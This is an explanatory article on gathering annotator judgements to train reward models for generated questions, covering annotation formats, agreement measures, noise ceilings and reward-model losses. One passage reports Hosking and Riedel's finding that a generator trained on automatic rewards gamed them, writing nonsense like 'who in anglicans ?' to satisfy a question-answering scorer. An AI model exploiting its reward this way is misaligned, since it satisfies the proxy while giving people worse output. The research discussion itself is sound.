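# Collecting human preference data to train reward models for generated questions

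## What is a reward model for generated questions, and why does it need human judgements?

Question generation is the task of producing a question from a context, such as a passage of text, a conversation or a research paper. A reward model for this task is a separate model that scores the quality of a generated question, given its context. Developers train it on the judgements of annotators, who read generated questions and say which are good. They then use its scores to train the model that writes the questions.

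Reward models for generated questions need human judgements because nobody has a formula for a good question. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, gives this as the general reason for collecting human preferences about language models. Developers cannot write down exactly what people want, so they collect examples of people's choices and train on those. Questions add a complication, because what makes a question good depends on its purpose.

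### Four questions and their standards

*Good Question! Statistical Ranking for Question Generation* (Heilman and Smith, 2010) describes a system that generates reading-comprehension questions. It produced "What did Los Angeles become known as the 'Queen of the Cow Counties' for?" from a Wikipedia sentence explaining that the city got the nickname by supplying beef to miners during the Gold Rush. A good reading-comprehension question is grammatical and clear, and its answer is in the article but can't be guessed by a student who hasn't read it.

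*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) defines a good clarifying question as one whose likely answer will be useful. In its example, a forum user wants help configuring environment variables on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, but forgets to say which version. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking for the make of the user's wifi card is bad because the answer wouldn't help solve the problem. Asking whether the user runs one exact kernel build is also bad, because a "no" would tell the helper little.

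When a doctor asks follow-up questions to narrow down a diagnosis, "Do you have a family history of breast cancer?" is better than "Has anyone in your family been sick?" because it seeks specific missing information, according to Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) in *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions A Case Study in Clinical Reasoning*. They want any question to be clear, focused and answerable by the person being asked. A medical question must also be accurate, be relevant to the diagnosis and avoid leading wording.

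In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) assess the questions reviewers ask about papers. They give credit for a question that asks why the paper's method modifies only certain attention weights and cites the section that describes the choice. They mark down "What if we increase the depth of the neural network?", which a reviewer could ask about almost any paper in the field.

These standards conflict. A reading comprehension question must be answerable from the passage, but a clarifying question is pointless if the context already answers it, and a reviewer's question counts as low-effort if the author can reply by quoting the paper. A scorer built for quizzes would therefore give low scores to good clarifying questions, so a developer who switches to another kind of question needs new judgements.

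### From judgements to a better question writer

The model that reads the Ubuntu post and writes a question is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect forum posts, each with a question someone asked in reply, and train the policy to imitate those questions.

After SFT, the policy writes text that sounds like forum questions, but it may still ask about the wifi card because SFT trains it to copy every example equally. Some examples aren't worth copying, such as "are you seriously asking this question?", which Rao and Daumé found among the replies in their data. Sharma and colleagues found a similar limit with reviewers' questions, where SFT reproduced the tone but little of the substance.

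So the developers bring in annotators. An annotator sees the Ubuntu post with two generated questions, one about the version and one about the wifi card, and picks the one about the version. The post, the two questions and the annotator's choice form a preference pair. The developers could instead ask for an absolute rating, where the annotator judges one question by itself, for example by answering yes or no to "would the answer help?" Either task is easier than writing a question from scratch, since Lambert notes that people find it far easier to tell a good output from a bad one than to produce a good one.

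A preference label is only relative, though. If the annotator had to choose between asking about the wifi card and asking about the exact kernel build, one would be labelled the better question even though both are poor. Lambert notes that in preference data generally, the chosen output is better than the alternative shown but may still be wrong.

The reward model trains on such labels from many posts until its scores tend to agree with the annotators' choices. It can then score questions that no annotator has seen. Given a new post about a printer that will not connect, it should score "Which printer is it?" above "Do you print often?" *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as proxies for human preferences that reduce the human work in training.

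Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to train the policy. The policy writes several questions for each of a large number of posts, the reward model scores every question, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring questions more likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted policy. Over time, the version question should replace the one about the wifi card, if the reward model has learned what the annotators cared about.

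### Why a reference question is a poor target

It would be cheaper to skip the annotators and score each generated question by its resemblance to a reference, a question that a person has already written. For years this was the standard way to evaluate question generators. The best-known metric, BLEU, measures what share of the short word sequences in the generated question also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L, a related metric, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both questions, even if other words come in between.

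*Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems* (Nema and Khapra, 2018) shows how a metric can favor the worse question. When the reference is "Who was the director of Titanic?", the fragment "director of Titanic?" scores 36.8 on a version of BLEU, while "Who was the director of?" scores 81.9. People can still answer the fragment, but they can't answer the higher-scoring question because it leaves out the name of the film.

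The larger problem is that one context usually supports many good questions. A better overlap formula might fix the example above, but it would not fix this. Rao and Daumé gave experts 500 forum posts, each with ten candidate questions, and assigned two experts to each post. For about 85% of the posts, both experts accepted more than two of the same candidates as valid. When the experts had to name the single best question, their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and both chose the question actually asked on the forum in only 20% of cases. A reference is one of several acceptable questions, and an overlap score penalises the others.

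Nguyen, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation*. They had people write a new question for each passage and answer in 748 examples from SQuAD, a standard collection of Wikipedia passages with questions and answers. They then scored the new questions against the original ones, as they would score machine-generated questions. The human questions got a BLEU score of 12.78, while questions from BART, a fairly small language model fine-tuned on SQuAD, got 19.53.

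Next, the annotators wrote another set of questions after seeing which words from the passage the original question had used. The score rose to 27.43. The passages and answers were the same, so the gain came from word choice. On a smaller set of 96 harder examples, the team also scored sentences that were not questions but reused the reference's vocabulary. All five reference-based metrics gave these non-questions higher scores than the new human questions.

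BLEU also correlated weakly with human ratings in a larger sample. *QGEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) collected human ratings of 3,000 questions on seven dimensions, such as clarity and answerability, and BLEU's correlation with those ratings ranged from 0.03 to 0.16. The correlations were low partly because the annotators gave most questions top marks, which left little variation for any metric to predict. But the ratings varied more on whether the question matched the intended answer, and BLEU's correlation there still reached only 0.16.

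### An early ranker trained on human ratings

The idea of learning a score from annotators is older than modern language models. Heilman and Smith's 2010 system, which had no neural network, used hand-written grammar rules to simplify each sentence of an article and turn it into as many questions as the rules allowed. Most of these questions were bad, such as "Who was the investment?" A statistical model then ranked the questions.

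To train the ranker, Heilman and Smith recruited fifteen university students, but discarded the ratings of one who had accepted nearly every question. Each student read an article and then checked roughly 100 questions generated from it against a list of faults, including bad grammar, vagueness and a missing answer. A question with no faults counted as acceptable. One student rated each of the 2,807 questions in the training set. The test set had 428 questions with three raters each, and a question counted as acceptable if at least two of them found no faults. Agreement among the raters, corrected for chance, was moderate at 0.42.

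The ranker was a logistic regression, a simple model that used 187 measurable features to estimate the probability that a rater would accept a question. The features included sentence length, counts of grammatical parts and the number of vague nouns. Of all the test questions, 27.3% were acceptable, compared with 52.3% of the fifth that the ranker placed highest. Most of the gain came from removing nonsensical questions, which fell from 20.6% of questions to 4.7%, and vague ones, which fell from 19.6% to 7.0%. Grammar improved much less.

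The ranker was effectively a reward model, and a few thousand quick ratings were enough to make it useful. However, the test questions came from just six articles, and nearly half of those ranked in the top fifth were still flawed. The ranker also had no influence on the rules used to generate questions, so it could only select from the questions they produced.

### What happened with automatic rewards

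By the late 2010s, neural networks had replaced the rules, and researchers had begun using reinforcement learning to train question generators directly on scores from other software. In *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, Hosking and Riedel (2019) asked whether this improved the questions, as earlier researchers had largely assumed.

They started with a generator that wrote a question to match a given passage and answer, then trained it further on several rewards. One measured how well a question-answering system recovered the intended answer from the generated question, which seems a fair proxy for relevance. Another measured how predictable the wording was to a language model, as a proxy for fluency. A third came from a discriminator, a network trained to tell generated questions from human ones, and rewarded the generator when its questions were classified as human.

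Training on the question-answering and language-model rewards together improved both scores. Hosking and Riedel then had three workers rate 300 questions from 1 (poor) to 5 (good).

| Source of the questions | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Generator before reinforcement learning | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| After training on question-answering and language-model rewards | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| After training on those two plus an adversarial discriminator | 2.89 | 2.82 |
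| Human-written questions | 4.67 | 4.72 |

The questions had become worse. One passage named John and Charles Wesley as founders of Methodism, with the word "anglicans" in brackets right after their names. The generator trained on the question-answering reward alone produced "who in anglicans ?", which makes no sense as a question but points the answering system to the right place in the text. With only the language-model reward, the generator kept repeating a stock phrase.

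Across the rated questions, the question-answering score correlated with human relevance ratings at 0.439, and the language-model score correlated with fluency ratings at 0.355. Low scores identified the worst questions quite reliably, so Hosking and Riedel suggested using the scores as a filter. But high scores did not separate decent questions from good ones, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high scores, where these rewards were least informative.

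Hosking and Riedel never trained a reward on human ratings, so their experiment shows that some plausible substitutes failed but leaves open whether human judgements would have done better. The discriminator's training data included human-written questions, but it was trained only to tell them from machine-generated ones, with no labels for which questions were good. Hosking and Riedel concluded that it had not learned even that distinction well enough to give a useful reward. *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (2020), a follow-up study, supplied some of the missing evidence, finding that only the rewards that tracked human judgement improved the questions.

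Some reward models still use automatic rewards. *Ask-E* (2026) trains a model to write questions of a suitable difficulty without human labels. A question receives the full reward of 1.0 when exactly one of two solver models gets it right, 0.2 when both do and −0.2 when neither does. Giving the lowest reward to questions that neither solver gets right seems to help because unclear questions tend to be among them. This kind of reward makes sense when difficulty is the goal and software can check the answers. A reviewer's question has no answer key, so a person has to judge whether it was worth asking.

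### More questions than people can read

People can judge only a small share of the questions. An annotator has to read a question's context before judging it, which meant an encyclopedia or news article for Heilman and Smith's students and a whole research paper, including figures and equations, for Sharma and colleagues' experts. Those experts judged 572 pairs of questions and papers. When the team trained the smaller of its two question-writing models, a single generation batch had 192 prompts with eight questions for each, or 1,536 questions, more than two and a half times the number the experts had judged. Training runs through many such batches, and the question-writing model changes as it learns, so later batches contain kinds of question the experts never saw. The reward model has to score all of them based on those few hundred judgements.

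## What are annotators asked to judge, and how far do they agree?

When a reward model has only a few hundred judgements to learn from, mistakes in them matter. Annotators make mistakes, and even experts often disagree with each other about questions. How much they disagree depends partly on developers' choices, such as which questions to show annotators and what to ask about them.

### Choosing the contexts and questions

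An annotation project begins with contexts, which should resemble the ones the finished policy will receive. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) collected questions meant to expose weaknesses in an argument, using as contexts 220 contributions to real debates on subjects from politics to airline policy. The choice of debate affected the labels, as annotators found 66% of the questions about airline policy useful, compared with 54% of those about *Moral Maze*, a radio debate programme.

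The developer also has to decide how many questions to show for each context. Showing several saves time, because the annotator reads the passage once and judges them all, but the labels then cover fewer contexts. Fu and colleagues got their 3,000 questions from 200 passages. For *Which questions should I answer?*, Wu, Mangla and colleagues (2024) collected 1,766 questions that a curious reader might ask, from 66 news articles, talks and short summaries. With only 66 texts, a reward model's training data has little variety in subject matter, however many questions come with each text.

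The questions should come from several sources, because questions from a single model tend to share faults. Fu and colleagues used fourteen model setups and added the human-written reference questions. Wu and colleagues used four language models and 61 questions written by people. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that preference data works best when it comes from the same family of models as the one in training, since models differ in the kinds of output they tend to produce. For question generation, that means including questions from the current policy.

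In *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) filtered chatbot responses so that annotators saw only pairs worth their time. They first dropped prompts that their own model already handled about as well as GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored the responses to the remaining prompts from 1 to 5. The team removed pairs with equal scores, which would teach the reward model nothing, and pairs with scores as far apart as 5 and 1, which it could presumably tell apart already. Annotators reviewed the remaining pairs and rejected nearly half, leaving only about 20% of the original samples.

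The human review improved the reward models slightly. Training on about 30,000 reviewed pairs instead of about 54,000 unreviewed ones raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 67.5% to 68.3% for the smaller of two models, and from 70.4% to 71.4% for the larger.

Annotators shouldn't know who or what wrote each question, in case they favor human writers or a particular model. Fu and colleagues hid this information, and Rao and Daumé shuffled the ten candidates for each forum post so that the original question didn't stand out.

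Sometimes it also makes sense to hide the context from annotators. Nema and Khapra wanted to know whether people could still understand questions with words missing. When they showed annotators a picture of a cat drinking milk along with "What is the drinking?", the annotators could fill in "cat" from the picture and call the question answerable, so Nema and Khapra removed the pictures. This only works when the wording is all that matters, because annotators can't judge whether a reviewer's question is worth asking without reading the paper under review.

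### Writing the criteria

Annotators can't answer "Is this a good question?" consistently because it is too vague. Calvo Figueras and Agerri instead asked whether a question could undermine the argument, and gave annotators three labels. A useful question has an answer that could challenge the argument. An unhelpful one is valid but unlikely to challenge the argument. An invalid one can't challenge it, and the annotator had to pick one of five reasons, such as faulty reasoning or being so general that it would fit any text. Annotators also had to write a short explanation whenever they called a question unhelpful. Calvo Figueras and Agerri say these reasons made the labels more consistent.

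Wu and colleagues asked annotators to rate how much a reader needs the answer to a question, on a scale from 1 to 5 with every point defined. A 3 means the question is related to the text but the reader wouldn't much mind if nobody answered it. A 5 means the text should definitely answer it. Annotators gave questions with grammatical or factual errors a separate "invalid" label, so they didn't have to decide how many points to deduct for a false assumption.

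### One pair of questions in each format

The same opinion can produce quite different data depending on how the annotator records it. Suppose someone argues that you can skip sunscreen today because Dr. Smith says it isn't needed in May. Question A, from Calvo Figueras and Agerri, is "Is Dr. Smith an expert in skin care?" Question B, invented for comparison, is "Which month did Dr. Smith mention?" An annotator looking for questions that test the argument should prefer A.

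| Format | What the annotator records | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | A is better | How much better A is, and whether either is good |
| Graded comparison | A is much better | Whether either is good |
| Ranking, with a third question C: "Do other experts in skin care agree with Dr. Smith?" | A, then C, then B | That A and C are close, while B is far behind |
| Scale from 1 to 5 for usefulness | A gets 5, B gets 1 | What is wrong with B |
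| Yes/no criteria | Both are clear and both relate to the argument, but only A could challenge it | Which is better when two questions pass every criterion |

A pairwise choice is quick, but the annotator's reading yields only one comparison. Ranking is more efficient, since putting five questions in order gives ten pairs. But they aren't independent, so if the annotator misreads one question and ranks it last instead of first, four of the pairs are wrong. Long rankings are also tiring. Li and colleagues had six versions of each medical follow-up question to compare, but showed annotators only five at a time to reduce the effort.

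One problem with graded scales is that people use them differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares scores with pairwise choices for judgements of aesthetic quality. The average score ranged from 2.30 for the harshest annotator to 3.65 for the most generous. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. Annotators' rankings were closer to the group's when they chose between pairs (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave scores (0.71 to 0.87). Some annotators never declared a tie, while others did for about a quarter of the pairs. Those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group.

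A scale can also be so lenient that annotators give mostly top marks, as happened with Fu and colleagues' three-point scale. On six of the seven criteria, the five best question writers weren't significantly different from the five worst. Turning such scores into preference pairs would mostly produce ties.

According to Lambert, developers who train reward models for chatbots usually prefer to have annotators compare responses rather than score them. Some early projects used an eight-point comparison scale, with no midpoint for ties, but kept only which response won. Researchers who evaluate question generators have been less consistent. *QAScore* (2022) describes earlier studies that used yes/no judgements, three-level ratings and choices between two questions. These differences make the studies' results hard to compare.

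The best evidence on formats for judging questions comes from Rao and Daumé, who had experts choose the single best question from a set of candidates and also mark whether each one was valid. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.15 on the best question but 0.58 on validity. The experts had different favorites but mostly accepted each other's. The figure rose to 0.87 when Rao and Daumé counted experts as agreeing if one's favorite was among the questions the other had marked valid.

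The medical annotators who ranked questions for Li and colleagues had the same difficulty. Some complained that none of the questions were good, and others that all of them were acceptable. They had to rank them anyway, and a ranking of five questions doesn't show whether they were all good or all bad.

A sensible compromise is to have annotators first judge each question on a few yes/no criteria, then compare the questions that pass, with ties allowed. This takes more clicks than a simple choice, but when the context is a research paper or a medical history, annotators spend most of their time reading it, so the extra clicks add little to the total time.

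### Who should judge

Annotators need to understand technical contexts to judge questions about them. Rao and Daumé used Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to hire ten people with experience running Unix-based systems. Calvo Figueras and Agerri chose journalists and fact-checkers who specialize in misinformation. *KNIGHT* (2026) had thirty subject experts answer multiple-choice questions generated in their own fields and flag faults, including questions with more than one correct answer.

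For exam questions, a teacher may be a better judge than a subject expert. *Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) asked school and university teachers to assess 21 questions about the Second World War on criteria such as clarity and usefulness for learning. The teachers could judge whether a question would help a student, but they came from various disciplines, and a chemistry teacher might well miss a historical error.

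People without special training can judge wording. *PARSE* (2026) had twelve native Persian speakers rate generated questions and answers for ambiguity and readability, and also for correctness, which is harder for a layperson to judge. Cheaper crowdworkers are a reasonable choice for rating wording, but a poor one for deciding whether a question would help a diagnosis.

The person who has to answer a question can judge some things that an expert can't. A patient can tell whether a doctor's question is understandable, while the doctor can tell whether the answer would be useful. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) split the rating of chatbots' answers to 30 medical posts between two such groups. Five physicians rated qualities such as medical accuracy and potential harm, and ten laypeople rated how easy the answers were to understand and how much they trusted them. The same division would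 suit medical questions. It is less suitable when the person answering has an interest in the result, such as an author who would prefer easy questions from reviewers.

Finding real experts online is difficult. Li and colleagues used Prolific, a website for finding study participants, to recruit people in the US who said they were physicians, nurses, pharmacists or paramedics. They couldn't require proof, so they added four medical test questions with answers set by two medical researchers. The hardest question was worth two points and the others one each, and candidates needed more than two points to pass. Only 12 of 40 people passed. Li and colleagues list the jobs of nine: four nurses, two pharmacists, two physicians and a medical assistant.

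The test removed most applicants, so self-reported jobs were not enough to establish expertise. But applicants could pass with two correct answers out of four, and the test measured medical knowledge, not the ability to recognize a good follow-up question. Li and colleagues accept that the annotators' expertise probably still varied.

Developers can test annotators on the judging task itself. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen annotators qualified to compare long research reports by matching the expected choice on at least 80% of trial pairs and then discussing the results with the lead annotator. Developers could do the same with pairs of questions, but they might select people who share their own taste, which would raise agreement without improving the labels.

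### Piloting the instructions

Even good annotators read the same instructions differently, so developers first test the instructions on a small batch. Nema and Khapra's annotators couldn't agree which information in a question counted as important. A group of ten then rated around 30 questions from each dataset and helped rewrite the guidelines. Wu and colleagues trained their annotators on 50 questions, and Fu and colleagues ran a trial on 100 that two education experts reviewed.

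Revision before the main annotation work can take a lot of labour. Calvo Figueras and Agerri needed three rounds before they were satisfied, and two annotators each judged 250 questions in every round. Each annotator therefore made 750 judgements, equivalent to 15% of the final dataset, before the main work began. Companies that buy preference data can expect something similar. Lambert describes a typical six-week contract in which the first weeks go to calibration and the buyer discards more of the early data than the later data.

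### Measuring agreement

Measuring agreement requires at least two annotators to judge the same questions independently. The simplest measure is the percentage of labels that match, but this can be misleadingly high when most questions deserve the same label. Two annotators who reject nearly every question will agree most of the time, even if they choose the few they accept at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

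κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators judge 100 questions, each marks 10 as good, and their labels match on 90. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have said "good" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "bad" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would have agreed 82% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had marked half the questions as good, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

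The lower figure seems to reflect real disagreement, not just a quirk of the formula. The two annotators agree that 85 questions are bad and 5 are good, and each also likes 5 questions that the other rejects. So they agree on only 5 of the 15 questions that at least one of them considered good. That is a serious disagreement for a project meant to find good questions, and it is hard to see in the 90% figure because most of the agreement is on bad questions.

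Skewed labels are common when the generator is strong. In *SciToT* (2026), people judged 100 generated search queries like those someone might write when trying to remember a scientific paper. They rated the queries highly relevant in 92.5% of judgements, but agreement beyond chance was limited, possibly because the labels were so skewed. *PairPref* (2026) includes an extreme case from a different task, where two annotators both used the same single label for all 400 items. They agreed 100% of the time, but kappa was undefined because its formula divides by zero in this case. Their agreement on these easy items also doesn't show whether they would agree on harder ones.

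### Agreement in datasets of questions

Four datasets show roughly how much agreement to expect. Two of them use Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works with more than two annotators and can count near misses on a scale as partial agreement.

| Dataset | Questions | Judgement | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Daumé | 5,000 candidates for 500 forum posts | Single best; valid or not | Ten technical experts, two per post | Kappa 0.15 for best, 0.58 for valid |
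| Fu and colleagues | 3,000 | Seven criteria, each scored 1–3 | Three computer science postgraduates | Alpha 0.18–0.56 at first, 0.43–0.80 after review |
| Wu and colleagues | 1,766 | Need for an answer, scored 1–5, or invalid | Three linguistics undergraduates, with two or three judging each question | Alpha 0.63–0.75 |
| Calvo Figueras and Agerri | 4,976 | Useful, unhelpful or invalid | Journalists and fact-checkers | Kappa 0.54 in the last pilot round |

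Rao and Daumé used a model to select candidate questions that people had asked about similar posts. Language models generated most of the other candidates.

Agreement is moderate in most of these, but the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Wu and colleagues used a version of alpha that penalizes a 4 against a 5 much less than a 1 against a 5, while a kappa for three separate labels counts every disagreement equally. Wu and colleagues' annotators were also well trained and had worked on similar tasks before. There is some evidence that their scores are meaningful beyond this small group, because the questions they rated highly were more likely to be answered later in the same text, with a correlation of 0.65.

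Fu and colleagues' scores improved after the first round, when annotators went back over suspicious labels. If one person had given a 1 where the other two had given a 3, that person checked the score again, and if the three had given a 1, a 2 and a 3, they discussed it. This corrected mistakes such as different scores for identical questions, and when two experts later checked 100 samples, they found over 96% of the labels accurate on every criterion. But the annotators now knew where they differed from their colleagues, so their revised labels were no longer independent. The first-round figures are therefore a better guide to what a new annotator working alone would produce.

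People can agree much more when the task is well defined. In *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), two computer science students independently scored twenty generated problems about graphs (networks of points and links). Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.90. The sample is small, but whether a graph problem is properly specified depends less on the judge than whether a question is worth asking.

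The annotators in *PARSE* judged 1,080 items, with three people judging each, and the average score for every criterion was above 4 out of 5. High averages like these are encouraging for anyone who wants to use the questions, but they are less useful for training a reward model, which also needs bad examples.

### Settling disagreements and setting aside a test set

Developers should calculate agreement before annotators' disagreements are resolved, or the figure will be too high. In *QUDEVAL* (2023), three linguistics students judged a shared set of questions, and the team calculated their agreement before resolving 25 questions that had no majority label on at least one criterion.

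The simplest way to settle a disagreement is a majority vote among three or more annotators, but two annotators can settle one through discussion. In *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two experts independently chose the better of two research ideas and then discussed the cases where they differed. Discussion can uncover a misreading that a vote would not, but it takes longer, and a confident annotator may pressure the other into agreeing.

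Wu and colleagues averaged the scores and rounded to the nearest whole number. Averages can be misleading when people have opposite views. If one annotator gives a question 1 and another gives it 5, the average is 3, which is the score for a question whose answer doesn't matter much, though neither annotator thought that. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead uses the share of people who prefer a response as the label, so the label is 0.75 if three of four prefer it. This makes most sense when people disagree because they want different things. It also requires several annotators per pair, which few question datasets have.

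Developers need to keep some of the labels out of training so they can test the reward model on them. It's safer to set aside whole contexts than individual questions, because a model trained on nine questions about a passage has already learned a lot about the tenth. Calvo Figueras and Agerri set aside 34 of their debate contributions, with 806 questions, and kept the labels private so that future language models wouldn't be trained on them.

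The contributions in the test set were chosen partly because their labels were the most balanced. Useful questions make up 43% of the test set and 67% of the public data, so a scorer that called every question useful would be right less often on the test set. This makes such a scorer easier to detect, but the selection also makes the test set less representative of ordinary debates.

### The noise ceiling

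Mistakes in the test labels limit how well any reward model can appear to do. Suppose that one question in each pair really is better, and that two annotators working independently choose the same one 77% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each errs at a rate of e, then:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.77

This gives an error rate of about 13%, so a reward model that always picked the better question would match a single annotator's labels only about 87% of the time. If a real model already scored 85% on those labels, further improvement could raise its score by only about 2 points.

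Having more annotators label each pair raises the highest accuracy a model can score. A majority of three is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same pair. At this error rate that happens about 5% of the time, so a perfect model would match about 95% of majority labels. This is a good reason to collect extra labels for the test set, even when the training set has just one per pair.

The calculation assumes that annotators make mistakes independently and at the same rate on every pair, but real pairs vary in difficulty. If annotators never erred on half the pairs and erred on 36% of the other half, they could still agree 77% of the time overall. A perfect model would then match about 82% of single labels, and taking the majority vote of three annotators would raise that to only about 85%.

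Annotators can also make the same error because they share a bias. Lambert lists favoring longer text among the known biases in preference data. If all three annotators prefer the longer question for that reason, they will agree, and a vote won't correct the error. A reward model that learned the same bias could even score above the supposed ceiling by matching their mistakes.

The evidence suggests that some comparisons are much harder to judge than others. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs, which makes the labels more reliable but also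 makes the test easier, because it leaves out the close calls.

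## How do judgements become a reward, and then a better question generator?

Once developers have set some labels aside for testing, they train the reward model on the rest and use its scores to improve the policy. The example throughout is the Ubuntu post, starting with the pair in which the annotator preferred the version question to the wifi question. Researchers have tested the usual training methods mainly on chatbots and mathematics problems, so their results may not hold for questions, although the formulas still apply.

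### Training on preference pairs

A reward model is usually a language model with a different final layer. It reads the post and a question and outputs a single number as the score, instead of predicting the next word. Developers often start from a copy of the policy. Touvron, Martin and colleagues did this for Meta's chatbot in *Llama 2* (2023) because a reward model that knew less than the chatbot might favor made-up facts.

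The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns two scores into a predicted preference. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two questions about the same post, then:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the partly trained reward model scores the version question 1.5 and the wifi question 0.5. The gap is 1.0, so the formula predicts that an annotator will prefer the version question 73% of the time. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's choice. For an annotator who chose the version question, it is −ln(0.73), or 0.31.

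| Score of chosen question minus score of rejected one | Predicted chance of the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 |

Each training step changes the model's weights to raise the chosen question's score relative to the rejected one's. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect. But the loss never reaches zero, so the model can keep widening the gaps on pairs it has seen. Touvron and colleagues trained on their data only once because longer training led to overfitting.

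The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the context leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 1.5 therefore doesn't mean that a question is good, or that it is as good as a question with the same score in a different context, such as one about someone's printer. The gap reflects how consistently people prefer one question, not how much better they think it is. If three out of four annotators choose the version question, the best-fitting gap is ln 3, or about 1.1, even if all three consider it only slightly better.

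Developers who have collected graded comparisons can use the grades in the loss. Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin from the gap between the two responses' scores, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried margins of 1 to 3, and also tried multiplying the loss by the same number instead. For a "much better" label and a gap of 1.0, the margin raises the loss from 0.31 to 2.13, while multiplication raises it to 0.94. Multiplication worked better. It reached 92.7% accuracy on RewardBench, a test of choosing between chatbot responses, while the margin and the plain loss both reached 91.5%. Even so, Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone trains only on which response won.

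Close comparisons are hard for the reward model, as they are for annotators. The helpfulness reward model that Touvron and colleagues trained matched 81% of their helpfulness labels when the annotator had called one response "significantly better", but only 55%, little more than chance, when the annotator had called it "negligibly better" or was unsure.

### Training on absolute ratings

Now suppose that annotators had instead answered three yes/no questions about each generated question. Is it clear? Is it relevant to the user's problem? Would the answer help? The developer can train one classifier per criterion, usually by giving a single language model several outputs. Sharma and colleagues took the per-criterion approach for reviewers' questions. Each classifier estimates the probability p that an annotator would say yes, and its cross-entropy loss is:

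loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. If the classifier gives the version question a 75% chance of having a helpful answer and the annotator says yes, the loss is 0.29. If the annotator says no, it is 1.39. After training, the developer adds up the probabilities to get the reward.

| Generated question | Clear | Relevant | Answer would help | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
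| What version of Ubuntu do you have? | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 2.60 |
| Are you running this exact kernel build? | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| What make is your wifi card? | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.10 |

Each of these scores can be interpreted on its own. If every candidate scores below 0.2 for helpfulness, the system can decide not to ask anything. A model trained on pairs gives it no basis for that decision. The developer can also see from the scores that the wifi question is clear but irrelevant.

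Classifiers are worse at separating two good questions. If annotators would say yes to both on every criterion, any difference in reward only reflects the classifier being more certain about one, which isn't necessarily the better question. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate chatbot responses from 1 to 5 and then compare them. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Adding the scores for each criterion creates another problem, because clarity and relevance can offset a useless answer.

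Ratings and pairwise comparisons can produce about equally accurate reward models. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same responses, and their best model trained on ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, against 92.7% for the best one trained from scratch on pairs. Training on the ratings first and then the pairs gave 93.7%. In their early experiments, turning ratings into pairs by comparing the scores worked less well than collecting real comparisons. A project that already has one kind of label therefore has little reason to replace it with the other, though it may gain from having both.

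### Picking the best of several questions

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n. The policy writes n questions about the post, the reward model scores them, and the system asks the highest-scoring one. Suppose only one in eight of the policy's questions is as good as the one about the version. With eight tries, the policy has a 66% chance of writing at least one that good, and a perfect reward model would find it.

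Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights alone, but it changes which questions users see. Researchers measure the change with the KL divergence. For each question the new system asks, they take the logarithm of how much more likely it is than under the original policy, and then average. Identical systems have a divergence of zero. For best-of-n, the usual formula is:

divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, we rank all the questions the policy might write from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest). Picking the best of n makes a question at rank u about n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. With n = 8, a question at the top becomes eight times as likely, while one in the middle becomes one-sixteenth as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor gives the formula, which comes to 1.20 for eight questions and 3.17 for 64.

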